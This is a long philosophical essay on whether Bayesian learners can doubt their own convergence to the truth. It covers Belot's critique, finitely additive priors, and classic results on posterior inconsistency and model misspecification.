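*The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) describes Belot's critics, including Huttegger, as largely accepting open-mindedness while attacking his other assumptions. This understates Huttegger's doubts about open-mindedness. But he doesn't consider those doubts decisive, and he is right, because Belot needs only some cases in which an open mind is permissible. Hyperion is a good candidate.

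Banning open-minded priors would not be enough, because a related problem affects every prior. Belot calls a snow forecaster high-low calibrated if her errors average out to zero in the long run, both on the days when she gave snow at least a 50 percent chance and on the days when she gave it less. As with ordinary calibration, a Bayesian forecaster is certain that she will achieve this. But in the game of adding blocks, the second player can choose the weather much as in Oakes's example, making it snow exactly when the forecaster thinks it unlikely, until one of the averages is off by more than a quarter. Repeating this on every turn keeps at least one average from settling at zero, so every Bayesian forecaster fails on typical streams. In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, Belot grants that this needn't trouble a practical statistician, since calibration in the infinite long run is remote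 from practical questions.

### Should topological size affect confidence?

The most natural objection is that "typical" in Belot's sense has little to do with "likely". *Pride and Probability* notes that the streams in which the share of heads tends to one half form a meagre set. This is because the second player in the game can add heads until their share passes 99 percent, then tails until it drops below 1 percent, and repeat this with tighter margins on every turn. So on a typical stream the share of heads swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever, which few people would expect of a real coin.

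Cisewski, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues (2018) argue in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that Belot's topological conditions for modesty are self-defeating, because they require extreme prior opinions about matters such as how relative frequencies behave in the limit. A learner who gave probability 1 to whatever is topologically typical would have to be certain, before the first coin toss, that the frequencies will never settle to a limit. They propose judging modesty by consensus instead, so that rival scientists count as modest if new facts can resolve their disputes.

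Huttegger makes a similar complaint. He takes Belot to rely on something like the principle that a topologically typical set should have positive probability. He sees no reason to accept it, since topology is a theory of closeness and limits, while probability is a theory of rational belief. No countably additive prior on a space like this could obey the principle anyway, because, as Belot himself notes, every such prior gives some typical set probability zero.

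This standard also ranks learners oddly. A learner who is certain from the start that the stream isn't periodic fails only on the periodic streams, which form a countable and therefore meagre set. The mixture learner, who takes both possibilities seriously, fails on a typical set, and so ranks below the dogmatic learner.

Topology is still relevant to learning. Schulte and Juhl (1996) observe that topology and the problem of choosing between theories on limited evidence both concern sequences and their limits. Failure is typical for an open-minded learner because some continuation of the data can always reverse the verdict, and for the same reason no method can decide the question. Topological facts can show that a question is hard, but not how likely anyone is to get it wrong.

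### Distinctions that only infinite data could draw

Huttegger's main reply is that nobody ever observes an infinite stream. For a learner with full support, the success set and the failure set are both dense, so every finite record is compatible with both eventual success and eventual failure. He concludes that a failure set is an artefact of describing the world in more detail than anyone can observe.

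He makes this precise with a construction due to the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. Standard probability theory starts from individual streams and builds events out of them. Kolmogorov started from events and treated two of them as the same if the prior gives probability zero to the cases where they differ. For a learner who gives each individual stream probability zero, "the stream begins 110" and "the stream begins 110 but is not 110000…" then count as one event, and the construction contains no individual streams. The failure set, which has probability zero, becomes the same as the impossible event, so convergence to the truth holds without exceptions.

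Huttegger anticipates the charge that he has only hidden the failure set more deeply. He answers that the construction merges events that finite observation can't tell apart. But the mixture prior shows that the construction doesn't follow the limits of observation. No finite data can distinguish a periodic stream from a nonperiodic one, yet the construction keeps those two events separate because the mixture learner gives each a probability of one half. The failure set disappears only because the learner gave it probability zero. In the same way, the possibility that the share of heads tends to 0.7 disappears for a learner certain that a coin's bias is one third. Huttegger grants that the events left after merging depend on the prior, which seems to concede most of what Belot needs.

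### What is left of the argument

Huttegger's case is stronger for questions that finite data can settle, because a learner with full support succeeds on every stream and its certainty does no harm. For questions like periodicity, a version of Belot's argument still holds without relying on topological size. A learner can prove, before seeing any data, that every possible record has a continuation on which it would fail. It might reasonably assign a one-in-a-million probability to being on such a stream, but standard Bayesianism doesn't allow even that. Someone can reject the idea that typical streams are likely and still think this restriction is a mistake about what rationality requires.

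Some who reply to Belot accept his criticism. In *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* (2015), Weatherson calls Belot's argument a good one against Bayesians who assign every event an exact probability, and he recommends allowing inexact ones. Huttegger came to a similar view of the standard theory. In *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), he holds that it can't adequately express the idea that some hypotheses may stay beyond the reach of any finite investigation, and he proposes a different kind of probability instead.

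## Can a coherent learner doubt its own convergence?

A coherent learner can doubt that it will find the truth if it assumes finite but not countable additivity. Finite additivity requires probabilities to add up over finitely many exclusive events, but not over infinitely many. Ramsey's betting argument supports only the finite rule, as long as nobody can place infinitely many bets at once. The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti held that rationality requires only finite additivity.

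### A lottery that the axiom forbids

De Finetti imagined a lottery with one ticket for every whole number. It seems reasonable, at least sometimes, to think such a lottery is fair, so that every ticket has the same probability of winning. If that probability were one in a million, two million tickets would have a total probability of 2, and any other positive probability would also add up to more than 1 over enough tickets. If it is zero, countable additivity implies that the probability of some ticket winning is also zero. Under finite additivity alone, every ticket can have probability zero even though some ticket is certain to win. Nielsen and Stewart stress in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* that de Finetti thought violating countable additivity should be permissible, not obligatory.

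Defenders of the axiom can reply with bets of their own. Someone who gives each ticket probability zero should be glad to sell a one-dollar bet on ticket 1 for half a cent, on ticket 2 for a quarter of a cent, and so on. The seller collects one cent in total and pays out a dollar whichever ticket wins. But this argument requires infinitely many bets, and it assumes that anyone who finds each bet fair must also find all of them together fair, which is close to the point in dispute.

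The same lottery can stop a learner from converging. Suppose the question is whether all ravens are black. Under countable additivity, the probability that the first nonblack raven appears after raven n shrinks to zero as n grows. So if a learner initially gives "all ravens are black" any positive probability, seeing enough black ravens will raise that probability as close to 1 as we like.

Suppose a learner's probabilities are only finitely additive. It gives one third to all ravens being black and another third to an ordinary prior on which the first nonblack raven is the first with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. On the remaining third, de Finetti's lottery picks the number of the first nonblack raven. After n black ravens, the learner's probability that all ravens are black is 1/(2 + 2⁻ⁿ), which is 0.4998 after ten ravens and still just under one half after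 a million. It never reaches one half because, under the lottery, the first n ravens are all black with probability 1, however large n is. So if all ravens are black, the learner will never find out. It can work this out in advance, so it gives its own failure a probability of one third.

This example shows where the proof of Lévy's theorem needs countable additivity. The proof replaces a hypothesis with one about finitely many observations that almost certainly has the same truth value. Here the natural substitute is "the first n ravens are black", but for this learner, the probability that it differs in truth value from the original hypothesis is at least one third, however large n is. The proof also needs the axiom earlier, in the argument about the trader who buys low and sells high. That argument limits the number of round trips within any fixed number of tosses, and extending the limit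 to infinitely many tosses requires countable additivity.

In *Beyond Finite Additivity*, Howson (2024) calls countable additivity indispensable for proving the well-known theorems that hold "with probability one". He adds that de Finetti thought finite additivity supports strong enough versions of these theorems.

### Does the axiom do the learning?

In *Realism, Convergence, and Additivity*, Juhl and Kelly (1994) used this dependence to argue the sceptic's case. They describe a coherent agent who keeps an open mind about a simple universal hypothesis until the data refute it, but still fails to converge to the truth on uncountably many data streams.

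Such an agent is easy to build. Suppose a learner observes a raven and a coin toss at each step. It gives probability one half to the hypothesis that all ravens are black and the coin is fair. It gives the other half to the hypothesis that the coin lands heads two thirds of the time and a nonblack raven eventually appears. Under this second hypothesis, the first nonblack raven is raven n with probability 1/(n(n + 1)). In fact all ravens are black, but the coin lands heads two thirds of the time. After 300 black ravens and 200 heads, the learner's odds are about 80,000 to one that a nonblack raven is coming, and they keep growing. Yet the learner gave probability zero to streams like this one, because it was certain that if all ravens were black, the share of heads would tend to one half. A simple rule converges to the truth on every stream: answer "yes" to "Are all ravens black?" until a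 nonblack raven appears, then answer "no".

Juhl and Kelly point out that countable additivity guarantees that the failure set has probability zero. Their charge seems right. Under this axiom, before any data arrive, every learner must have some number N such that it is 99 percent sure that the first nonblack raven won't come later than raven N. N can be enormous, but the learner can't think that the first exception is equally likely to come at any stage, however late. A sceptic about induction might well think that. So part of what looks like the achievement of learning was built into the learner from the start.

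### A learner who is certain to fail

In *Bayesian humility* (2015), the philosopher Adam Elga uses this dependence to reply to Belot. He argues that the charge of pride fails against Bayesians who reject countable additivity, since they can allow even extreme humility. In his example, a learner considers whether the long-run share of heads is 0.9. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2020) describes this learner as giving probability 1 to becoming certain of the wrong answer.

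Two coins and de Finetti's lottery are enough to produce this effect. Suppose a learner believes that someone will toss one coin for a while and then switch permanently to another. One coin lands heads 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, each is equally likely to come first, and the lottery determines how many tosses come before the switch. The learner is certain that the switch will happen, but for any given number of tosses, it is also certain that the switch comes later. It therefore always attributes every toss it has seen to the first coin.

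Each head therefore multiplies by nine the odds that the 90 percent coin came first, in which case the long-run share is 0.1. After nine heads in ten tosses, those odds are 9⁸, or about 43 million to one. After the switch, results from the second coin eventually dominate the record. The learner knew from the beginning that it would then become certain of the wrong long-run share, 0.1 if the second coin is the 90 percent coin and 0.9 if it is the 10 percent coin.

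Cisewski and colleagues objected that Elga's proof conditions on events of probability zero. They offered a variant in which the learner's probability for the hypothesis stays at one half whatever the learner sees. The two-coin learner behaves like this if the opening coin is always fair, since its tosses then give no evidence about which coin will follow.

They also complained that Elga's learner is humble about only one hypothesis and remains certain of success on others. Nielsen and Stewart think this misreads the debate. As they understand Belot, he says that learners should sometimes be permitted to give typical failure sets positive probability, not that they must. De Finetti said the same about thinking the lottery fair. On that reading, one coherent learner who gives such a set positive probability is enough to answer Belot.

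Nielsen and Stewart nevertheless prove the stronger result that a finitely additive learner can give positive probability to every one of its typical failure sets. Their construction mixes two parts. The first, with a weight of, say, 0.7, is an ordinary prior, such as the uniform prior for a coin. The second, with a weight of 0.3, gives every set of streams a probability of 0 or 1, and every typical set a probability of 1. Any typical failure set then has a probability of at least 0.3. Nielsen and Stewart are inclined to doubt that topology matters to confidence, but their reply works even if it does.

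### Is this modesty?

Gong and colleagues deny that these learners are modest. They call a stream deceptive for a hypothesis if the learner's probability converges to certainty in the wrong answer. This is worse than wavering forever or staying near one half, because the learner can't distinguish it from success.

Ordinary learners have deceptive streams too. The uniform coin learner is certain that the share of heads will converge, and it stays certain even when runs of heads and tails keep doubling in length, so that the share never converges. But it gives such streams probability zero, whereas Gong and colleagues object to learners that give deception a positive probability and then ignore it.

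The mixed learner, for example, starts with a probability of 0.3 that the share of heads will swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever, as it does on typical streams. All of that 0.3 comes from the part that assigns only probabilities of 0 and 1. At every length, this part gives probability 1 to one particular finite record, so it drops out as soon as the data depart from that record. Only the uniform learner then remains, and it is certain that the share won't swing forever. The mixed learner's own prior therefore gave a 30 percent chance that it would be certain of a falsehood from then on.

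Suppose the learner has to make a series of decisions that depend on whether the share will swing forever. It bases each decision on its current probability that the share will, which soon becomes zero and stays there. As Gong and colleagues put it, "Certainty is certainty, full stop." Once the probability is zero, the 30 percent the learner originally gave to being deceived makes no difference to anything it does.

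Nielsen and Stewart give another construction that avoids this deception. They show that any assignment of probabilities to finite records can be extended so that every typical set has probability 1. One such learner bets on every finite series of tosses exactly as if the coin were fair, but is certain that the share of heads will swing forever. Gong and colleagues reply that no data could shift this certainty. If we mix this learner with an ordinary one that agrees with it about all finite records, the mixture is no longer certain of endless swinging, but the probability it gives to it never changes.

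Their objection succeeds against the two-coin learner and the mixed learner, whose doubts mean little because they vanish for reasons unrelated to the question. But it doesn't show that finitely additive learners can't be modest. The raven learner with the lottery never becomes certain of the wrong answer. As black ravens accumulate, the probability it gives to its own failure rises from one third towards one half. It becomes almost certain that the next million ravens will be black, but it always gives "all ravens are black" less than an even chance. It can therefore never learn that all ravens are black, however many it sees. Whether that is modesty or stubbornness depends on whether anyone has good reason to treat exceptions like tickets in de Finetti's lottery.

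### How much convergence survives?

Michael Nielsen asked in 2021 what a finitely additive learner needs in order to converge. He studied almost-uniform convergence, which constrains how fast the learner converges as well as whether it does. For any small probability, we must be able to set aside a collection of streams less probable than that, so that for each level of accuracy, the same number of observations is enough on every remaining stream. A countably additive learner that converges almost surely by its own prior also converges almost uniformly, but a finitely additive learner that converges almost surely may not.

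Nielsen's theorem said that a learner converges almost uniformly exactly when it meets two conditions:

- **Approximation.** For every hypothesis and every margin, some hypothesis that finitely many observations would settle has the same truth value, except with a probability below the margin.
- **Countable additivity on conditional hitting times.** The probability that the learner's confidence in a hypothesis will ever pass a given level is the limit of the probabilities that it will have done so by the nth observation.

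The raven learner breaks the approximation condition, and the two-coin learner breaks the other condition. The two-coin learner's confidence that the long-run share is 0.9 passes 60 percent as soon as there have been more tails than heads. It is certain that this will happen eventually, because the coin that favours tails gets a long turn either first or last. But for any fixed number of tosses, it assigns a probability of less than 5/9 to this having happened by then. The 5/9 is the sum of 1/2, the probability that the tails coin comes first, and 1/18, the probability that the heads coin comes first and tails take the lead anyway.

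*Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, September 2026) showed that half of the theorem is false. The two conditions are necessary for a learner to converge almost uniformly, but they are not sufficient.

Nielsen's proof makes two choices in the wrong order. It fixes a level of accuracy and then finds a small set of streams to set aside, but almost-uniform convergence requires one small set that works for every level of accuracy. With countable additivity, we can easily repair this by setting aside streams with a probability of at most 1/200 for the first level, 1/400 for the second, and half as much for each level after that, which adds up to at most 1/100. Finite additivity doesn't guarantee this limit on the total. De Finetti's tickets, for example, each have probability zero but together have probability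 1.

To show that this gap matters, Khan and colleagues built a learner that falls into it. Call a stream special if it has a single 1, at place k, and zeros everywhere else. Part of the learner's prior is countably additive and gives every special stream positive probability. The rest is a lottery over the special streams that gives each one probability zero. The question is whether the stream is neither special nor all zeros. When the 1 appears in a special stream, the learner's probability for the wrong answer is 1/2 if k is odd, 1/3 if k is twice an odd number, 1/4 if k is four times an odd number, and so on.

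The lottery is certain to pick a k divisible by any given power of 2, even though no whole number is divisible by all of them. So for any given tolerance, it gives probability 1 to the error being within that tolerance, which is enough for the hitting-time condition. But whichever small set of streams we set aside, the rest include infinitely many with the same error, say 1/5, at later and later times, so no single number of observations brings the error below 1/5 on all of them. The learner still converges almost surely and lacks only the common pace.

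The proofs of several of Nielsen's other results also failed. Khan and colleagues gave new proofs of two of them. The first is that uncountably many learners violate countable additivity and still converge almost uniformly. The second is that the hitting-time condition fails for certain learners in Nielsen's paper that meet the approximation condition but don't converge almost surely. Khan and colleagues also proved that the two conditions together imply almost-sure convergence for a family of learners that includes their own, but they left open whether this is true of all learners. It is also open whether uncountably many learners meet the hitting-time condition without the approximation condition, as Nielsen claimed, and what should replace his theorem.

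They also proved that a learner can violate countable additivity and still give probability 1 to finding the truth about every hypothesis. So a learner that gives up the axiom can doubt its own convergence but doesn't have to. Huttegger notes that mathematicians had already proved convergence theorems for one natural class of finitely additive probabilities.

In their 2018 paper *An Axiomatic Theory of Inductive Inference*, Luciano Pomatto and Alvaro Sandroni argued that the worry about pride extends to finitely additive learners, since some of them also converge to the truth on a hard kind of inference problem. Nielsen and Stewart reply that what matters is that some finitely additive learners are not fully confident of solving such problems. That answers Belot, who asked only that coherent learners be allowed to doubt their own convergence. But it gives up the hope that coherence could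 settle how confident a learner should be of its own success, and leaves that to the choice of prior.

### Keeping the axiom and changing something else

Weatherson keeps countable additivity and gives up exact probabilities. On his view, a learner's opinion can be a set of probability functions, all updated on the same data. Suppose the set contains every mixture of fair tosses with periodic streams. After any finite record, some members of the set give "periodic" a probability above 0.99 and others give it less than 0.01. Each member assigns probability 1 to its own convergence to the truth, but the learner as a whole never settles and need not expect to. However, a learner with a set this wide learns nothing about the question from any amount of data. A learner with a narrower set can learn, but someone has to decide which priors to leave out, and the more the remaining ones agree, the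 closer the learner comes to the confidence that Belot criticized.

Huttegger replaces the ordinary infinite stream with a sequence of ν tosses that the learner watches, where ν is larger than every ordinary whole number. He uses nonstandard analysis, a rigorous theory of such unlimited numbers and of infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. Every possible sequence of ν tosses has a positive probability, though it may be infinitesimal.

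In this setting, convergence splits into two properties. A learner's opinion has limited fluctuation if it changes noticeably only an ordinary finite number of times, and Huttegger shows that every Bayesian learner is almost certain that its opinion has this property. Converging to the truth is harder. The opinion must be infinitesimally close to the truth at every unlimited stage, so ordinary finite amounts of data can bring it as close as we like. A learner expects to converge to the truth exactly when it thinks evidence from the unlimited stages would add nothing noticeable.

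His example is the hypothesis that the last of the ν tosses lands heads. For a learner who thinks the coin is fair, the probability stays at one half until the last toss and then jumps to 0 or 1. It changes noticeably only once, but no ordinary amount of data brings it closer to the truth, and the learner knows this. By contrast, a learner can reasonably expect to approach the truth about whether the share of heads tends to one half.

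This lets a learner say which questions it thinks are out of reach, and unlike the two-coin learner, it isn't deceived. But learners with different priors may disagree about which questions those are. The doubt about the last toss also doesn't apply to an ordinary infinite stream, which has no last toss. As Huttegger says, the classical theorem remains true of ordinary streams, so a learner who keeps countable additivity and exact probabilities must still be certain that it will find out whether such a stream is periodic.

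## When do Bayesian learners fail in fact?

A Bayesian learner's certainty that it will converge to the truth comes from its prior, so that certainty can't show whether it will. The learner can fail because its prior gives too little probability to hypotheses near the truth, because no data can distinguish the truth from its rivals, or because the truth is not among its hypotheses.

### A prior that covers the truth and misses it

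For a coin or a die, a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth is consistent there. In *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963), Freedman proved that this condition is not enough when an observation can take infinitely many values. For any such true distribution and any false one, he could construct a prior that meets the condition but leads the learner, with probability 1, to certainty in the false distribution.

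*On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) gives a case that can be pictured with a coin. A learner repeatedly counts how many tosses the coin takes to land heads. The chance of heads is 1/4, but the learner becomes certain that it is 3/4.

A fairly simple prior has this effect. The learner puts half its probability on the false hypothesis that the chance is 3/4, and divides the other half among "truncated" hypotheses, numbered m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Hypothesis m gives the counts from 1 to m the same relative probabilities as the truth does, and gives larger counts probability zero. As m grows, these hypotheses come as close to the truth as we like, so every neighbourhood of the truth has positive probability. But the prior weight of hypothesis m shrinks extremely fast, in proportion to (1/2)^(2ᵐ).

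After 100 counts, the largest will typically be about 17, which rules out every truncated hypothesis with a smaller m. The remaining ones fit the data better than the false hypothesis does by a factor of about 9¹⁰⁰, or 2³¹⁷, but their prior weight is only about one part in 2¹³¹⁰⁰⁰. More data make the problem worse, because each new record count rules out the remaining hypotheses with the most prior weight faster than the others can gain on the false one. The counts average about four and the false hypothesis predicts an average of 4/3, yet the learner's confidence in it still tends to 1.

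According to Freedman, Bayesian learners can fail because a finite sample carries information about only finitely many values, while the learner has to draw conclusions about all of them. A strong prejudice about the tail of the distribution, where the rare large values lie, can then keep the learner from converging to the truth. Freedman also showed that some priors with full support are consistent only at a meagre set of hypotheses. Belot adds that such priors are topologically typical, though this is no evidence that anyone would choose one.

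Some priors for this problem are consistent at every hypothesis. One way to construct such a prior is to break up a stick of length 1. A random fraction of the stick becomes the probability of the value 1, an independent random fraction of what remains becomes the probability of the value 2, and so on forever. Freedman's extension lets a learner set its opinions about the first thousand values, say, almost freely, and use the stick only for the rest. So there is always a consistent prior very close to any inconsistent one.

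### A respectable prior that never settles

Priors more natural than Freedman's can also be inconsistent. This answers a reply that Diaconis and Freedman report Bayesians tended to give, that nobody would ever use a prior like his. In *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, Freedman and Diaconis (1983) showed that a consistent stick-breaking prior can become inconsistent when mixed with a lump of probability on one particular distribution. The statistician Harold Jeffreys had recommended similar mixtures for testing hypotheses.

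Their 1986 example uses a prior that a practising Bayesian had proposed. A learner repeatedly measures a fixed quantity. All it knows about the distribution of the measurement errors is that positive and negative errors of the same size are equally likely. Its prior for that distribution is a Dirichlet prior, a common type related to the stick-breaking recipe. The prior is centred on the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails.

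Suppose a Bayesian learner is estimating a quantity from noisy measurements, and the true value is 0. Diaconis and Freedman found a smooth error distribution, with its highest peak at zero and a smaller peak on each side, for which the learner's estimate never converges. In large samples, the estimate is close to a fixed value γ about half the time and close to −γ the other half. The average of the measurements does converge to 0.

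This happens because the learner ends up estimating almost as if it were sure the errors followed the Cauchy curve. It scores each candidate value θ by the average of log(1 + (x − θ)²) over the measurements x, and lower is better. Suppose every error is either +2 or −2, equally often. The true value, 0, scores 1.61, but 1.73 and −1.73 both score 1.39. Because the Cauchy curve has heavy tails, a value very close to half of the measurements and far from the others can score better than one moderately far from all of them. Which of the two wrong values scores better depends on which error has occurred more often so far, and that keeps changing forever. The three-peaked distribution is a smoothed version of this case.

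The same prior works when the error distribution is strongly single-peaked, so the failure requires an unlucky combination of prior and truth. Diaconis and Freedman nevertheless warned more generally that when a problem has very many unknowns, "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have".

They also described consistency without referring to true chances. Under some continuity conditions, a learner's prior is consistent exactly when every other Bayesian, whatever their prior, is sure that the two of them will eventually make nearly the same forecasts. Every learner is certain under its own prior that it will succeed, but all other learners share that certainty only if its prior is consistent.

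### How much weight near the truth is enough?

The standard repair uses a stricter notion of closeness. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a hypothesis from the truth is the average amount, per observation, by which the logarithm of the truth's likelihood exceeds that of the hypothesis. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For a coin whose chance of heads is p and a hypothesis that it is q, the divergence is

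p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

*On Bayes Procedures* (Schwartz 1965) proved that a learner with independent observations succeeds if two conditions hold. First, its prior gives positive probability to the set of hypotheses within any given divergence of the truth, however small. Second, for each neighbourhood of the truth, there is a test that decides between the truth and the hypotheses outside the neighbourhood, with chances of error that shrink to zero at a common pace for all those hypotheses.

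The proof compares two exponential rates. Suppose the test guarantees that the likelihood of the outside hypotheses, taken together, falls relative to the truth's at a rate of at least 0.01 nats per observation. For hypotheses within a divergence of 0.005 from the truth, the rate is at most 0.005. The odds favouring these closer hypotheses over the outside ones therefore grow at least as fast as e^(0.005n), where n is the number of observations. This eventually overcomes any prior disadvantage, as long as the closer hypotheses' prior weight isn't zero.

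The prior with the truncated hypotheses fails the first condition because no hypothesis with positive weight has a small divergence from the truth. Each truncated hypothesis has an infinite divergence because it gives probability zero to counts that will eventually occur, and the false hypothesis has a divergence of about 2.2 nats.

Schwartz's conditions are sufficient but not necessary for consistency, as one of her own examples shows. Its hypotheses have a single parameter between 0 and 1/2, whose true value is 0. A hypothesis with a small parameter differs from the truth mainly by making observations in a short interval almost impossible. As the parameter approaches 0, the interval shrinks, but the penalty for an observation landing there grows so fast that the divergence increases without limit. A uniform prior is still consistent, because it gives enough weight to parameters so small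 that no observation has yet landed in their intervals. A prior whose density falls very rapidly as the parameter approaches 0 is inconsistent.

The conclusion also depends on what the learner is trying to estimate. Bariletto and Walker (2025), in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, note that the divergence condition is enough for the learner to get the probability of any interval approximately right, but not to find the density, the curve that describes how probability is spread within the interval. In a counterexample that Andrew Barron devised in 1988, the truth is a flat density of 1 between 0 and 1. The prior puts half its weight on smooth curves, with very little near the flat one, and half on step functions, which cut the interval into many equal pieces and have density 2 on half of them and 0 on the rest.

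A step function that is high at all n observed points has 2ⁿ times the likelihood of the truth. When the pieces are very fine, roughly one step function in 2ⁿ is high at all of these points, so the higher likelihood offsets the rarity, and the total weight of the step functions shrinks only about as fast as 1/n. The weight of the smooth curves repeatedly falls much further. The learner therefore repeatedly becomes nearly certain that the density is a step function, even though every step function wrongly rules out half of the interval.

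Bariletto and Walker point out that this is the only known counterexample of its kind, and that the same prior is consistent at every other density in its model. For a broad class of models, they prove that such a failure requires a match between the prior and the true density that nobody could arrange without already knowing that density. They conclude that such failures shouldn't worry anyone in practice. That seems right for estimating densities from independent observations. But they assume that the prior gives enough weight near the truth in the Kullback–Leibler sense, and the measurement-error prior does not.

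### Hypotheses that no data can tell apart

Even an ideal prior can't help when hypotheses are not identifiable, meaning that the learner's data can't distinguish between them. The denomination of Belot's coin is an example. If the "nickel" and "quarter" hypotheses assign the coin the same bias, the ratio of their probabilities never changes, however the tosses land.

The learner's opinion about the denomination may still change. Suppose it starts out thinking that 80 percent of the coins that favour heads are quarters, but only 10 percent of those that favour tails are. If it gives the two biases equal odds, its initial probability for a quarter is 0.45. If the coin favours heads, that probability converges to 0.8, whether or not the coin is a quarter. The prior alone determined this limit, even though the change looks like learning.

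An AI that infers people's values from their behaviour faces the same problem if different values would lead to the same behaviour. Only a different kind of evidence can solve it, as weighing the coin would. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, doubt that putting a prior on an unidentifiable quantity solves anything. They think it more scientific to report the range of values the data allow for it.

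### When the truth is not on the list

Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only the biases 0.4 and 0.7. By the formula above, the divergence from the truth is about 0.020 nats for 0.4 and 0.087 nats for 0.7. The difference, 0.067 nats per toss, is the average rate at which evidence builds up in favour of 0.4. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, a learner who began with even odds favours 0.4 over 0.7 by roughly 800 to 1. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds are about 10²⁹ to 1, and the learner is almost certain of a bias that the coin doesn't have.

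*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) describes this behaviour in general. Under certain conditions, the posterior of a misspecified learner becomes confined to the hypotheses in the model and the prior's support that diverge least from the true distribution. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the result to infinite-dimensional models, provided that the model's complexity is limited and the prior puts enough weight near the best hypotheses.

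Berk also showed that the posterior need not settle down within this set. If the fair coin's learner considers only 0.4 and 0.6, the two are equally far from the truth, and its odds for 0.6 are 1.5 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. After 10,000 tosses this difference is typically around 100 either way, which gives odds of more than 10¹⁷ to 1 for one of the two values. But the difference will change sign again, and the learner will go from being nearly certain of one false value to being nearly certain of the other. Oddly, the learner's forecast was perfect before the first toss, when it gave heads a probability of exactly one half, and the data drove it away from there. *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009) works through the same effect with measurements that come from two overlapping bell curves.

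The closest hypothesis in Berk's sense may also be a poor choice for the purpose at hand. Suppose a coin lands heads one time in ten, and the learner considers only "never" and "half the time". The first head eliminates "never", so the learner becomes certain of one half. Always forecasting one half gives an average squared error of 0.25, while always forecasting 0 would give 0.1. Throughout, the learner is as sure as any other Bayesian that it will eventually succeed. Gelman and Shalizi stress that a wrong model can have anything from no effect to a very large effect on the quantities a scientist cares about.

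### When the best available hypothesis loses

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tested whether a misspecified learner will at least find the best hypothesis it has. They used one of the most common tasks in statistics, fitting a curve to noisy points.

In their simplest set-up, each data point depends on a fair coin toss. On heads, the computer draws a horizontal position x at random between −1 and 1 and sets the height y to noise around zero. On tails, it places the point exactly at (0, 0). The right curve is therefore the flat line y = 0. The learner considers polynomials of every degree up to 50 and puts a substantial share of its prior on the simplest model, which contains the flat line. Its only mistake is to assume that the noise is equally strong everywhere, when about half the points have none.

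Those exact points look easy to learn from because they lie on the correct line, but with 100 points the learner chose a wiggly curve that predicted badly. When it trained only on the noisy points, it predicted well. In further experiments, the posterior moved to increasingly complicated and worse models as the data grew. Varying the priors and the true curve gave the same pattern. When the learner had one large model of fixed size, it eventually recovered, but it needed far more data than a correct model would have.

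This happens because the learner's forecasts average over many hypotheses. The wiggly curves all pass close to zero at x = 0 and spread out on either side, so a mixture of them can be precise there and vague everywhere else, which no single hypothesis in the model can be. By the logarithmic score, which Bayesian updating rewards, the mixture forecasts at least as well as the flat line, although nearly every curve in it does much worse. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. The learner gives good probabilities for the next point but fails to find the right curve or make a good single guess at the next height.

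Grünwald and van Ommen note that finite experiments can't prove inconsistency in the limit. Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, gave a proof for a related task. They constructed a problem of sorting items into classes in which the learner's error rate stays above the best achievable rate by a fixed margin, however much data it gets. Together, the two results are a serious objection to the view that a slightly wrong model leads to slightly wrong conclusions, because the learner passed over the best hypothesis even though it had plenty of prior weight.

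### A learner inside the world it models

A longer list of hypotheses can still leave out the true one. Gelman and Shalizi say that in their work with social data they have never seen a model that came close to being complete. However many hypotheses they think of, they find others they can't dismiss. Adding a hypothesis called "something else" doesn't help much, because the learner can't condition on data without knowing how probable the data would be if "something else" were true.

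A learner that is part of the world it models cannot have a complete list of possible worlds. AI researchers call such a learner an embedded agent, and they call the assumption that the true world is on its list realizability. One obstacle is computation. A short description of the world might fit in the learner's memory, but to work out exactly what that description implies, the learner would have to simulate everything that happens, including its own computer running the simulation. It would also have to do this for every other world on the list.

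A second obstacle would remain even if computation were unlimited. Someone with a copy of the learner's program, such as a rival trader, could run it before each step and then produce whichever bit the learner considers less likely, like the contrary weather in Oakes's example. As in that example, the learner's prior probability for the whole stream is zero. Every stream on the learner's list has a positive prior probability, so this stream cannot be on the list, whatever else the list contains.

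The argument shows that an exact list of possibilities must leave something out. The omission may not matter, because most of the world isn't arranged to contradict anyone's forecasts. But a theorem that requires the truth to be on the list can't by itself guarantee that a learner with an exact list will succeed.

### Checking the model against the data

Gelman and Shalizi's remedy is to check the model after computing the posterior. The statistician uses the fitted model to simulate new data sets and compares them with the real one. If the real data look unlike anything the model produces, the model is wrong, and the differences suggest how to change it.

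The learner that considers only 0.4 and 0.7 would fail this check. If the bias were 0.4, 1,000 tosses would give about 400 heads, with a standard deviation of about 15, so 500 heads is more than six standard deviations too high. The check reveals the problem even if no one has considered that the coin might be fair.

Gelman and Shalizi describe how this worked in a study of American voters. Their first model assumed that income affected voting equally in every state. Plots of the data against the fitted curves showed that it didn't, so they let the effect vary, and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. That model failed too when they tried to add ethnic groups after the 2008 election, so they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that a model was true.

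Diaconis and Freedman recommend a similar exercise, the "what if" method, before any data arrive. One invents data, computes the posterior, and asks whether one could accept it. Someone who tested the measurement prior on invented data with three-peaked errors would see the estimate jump back and forth and would choose a different prior.

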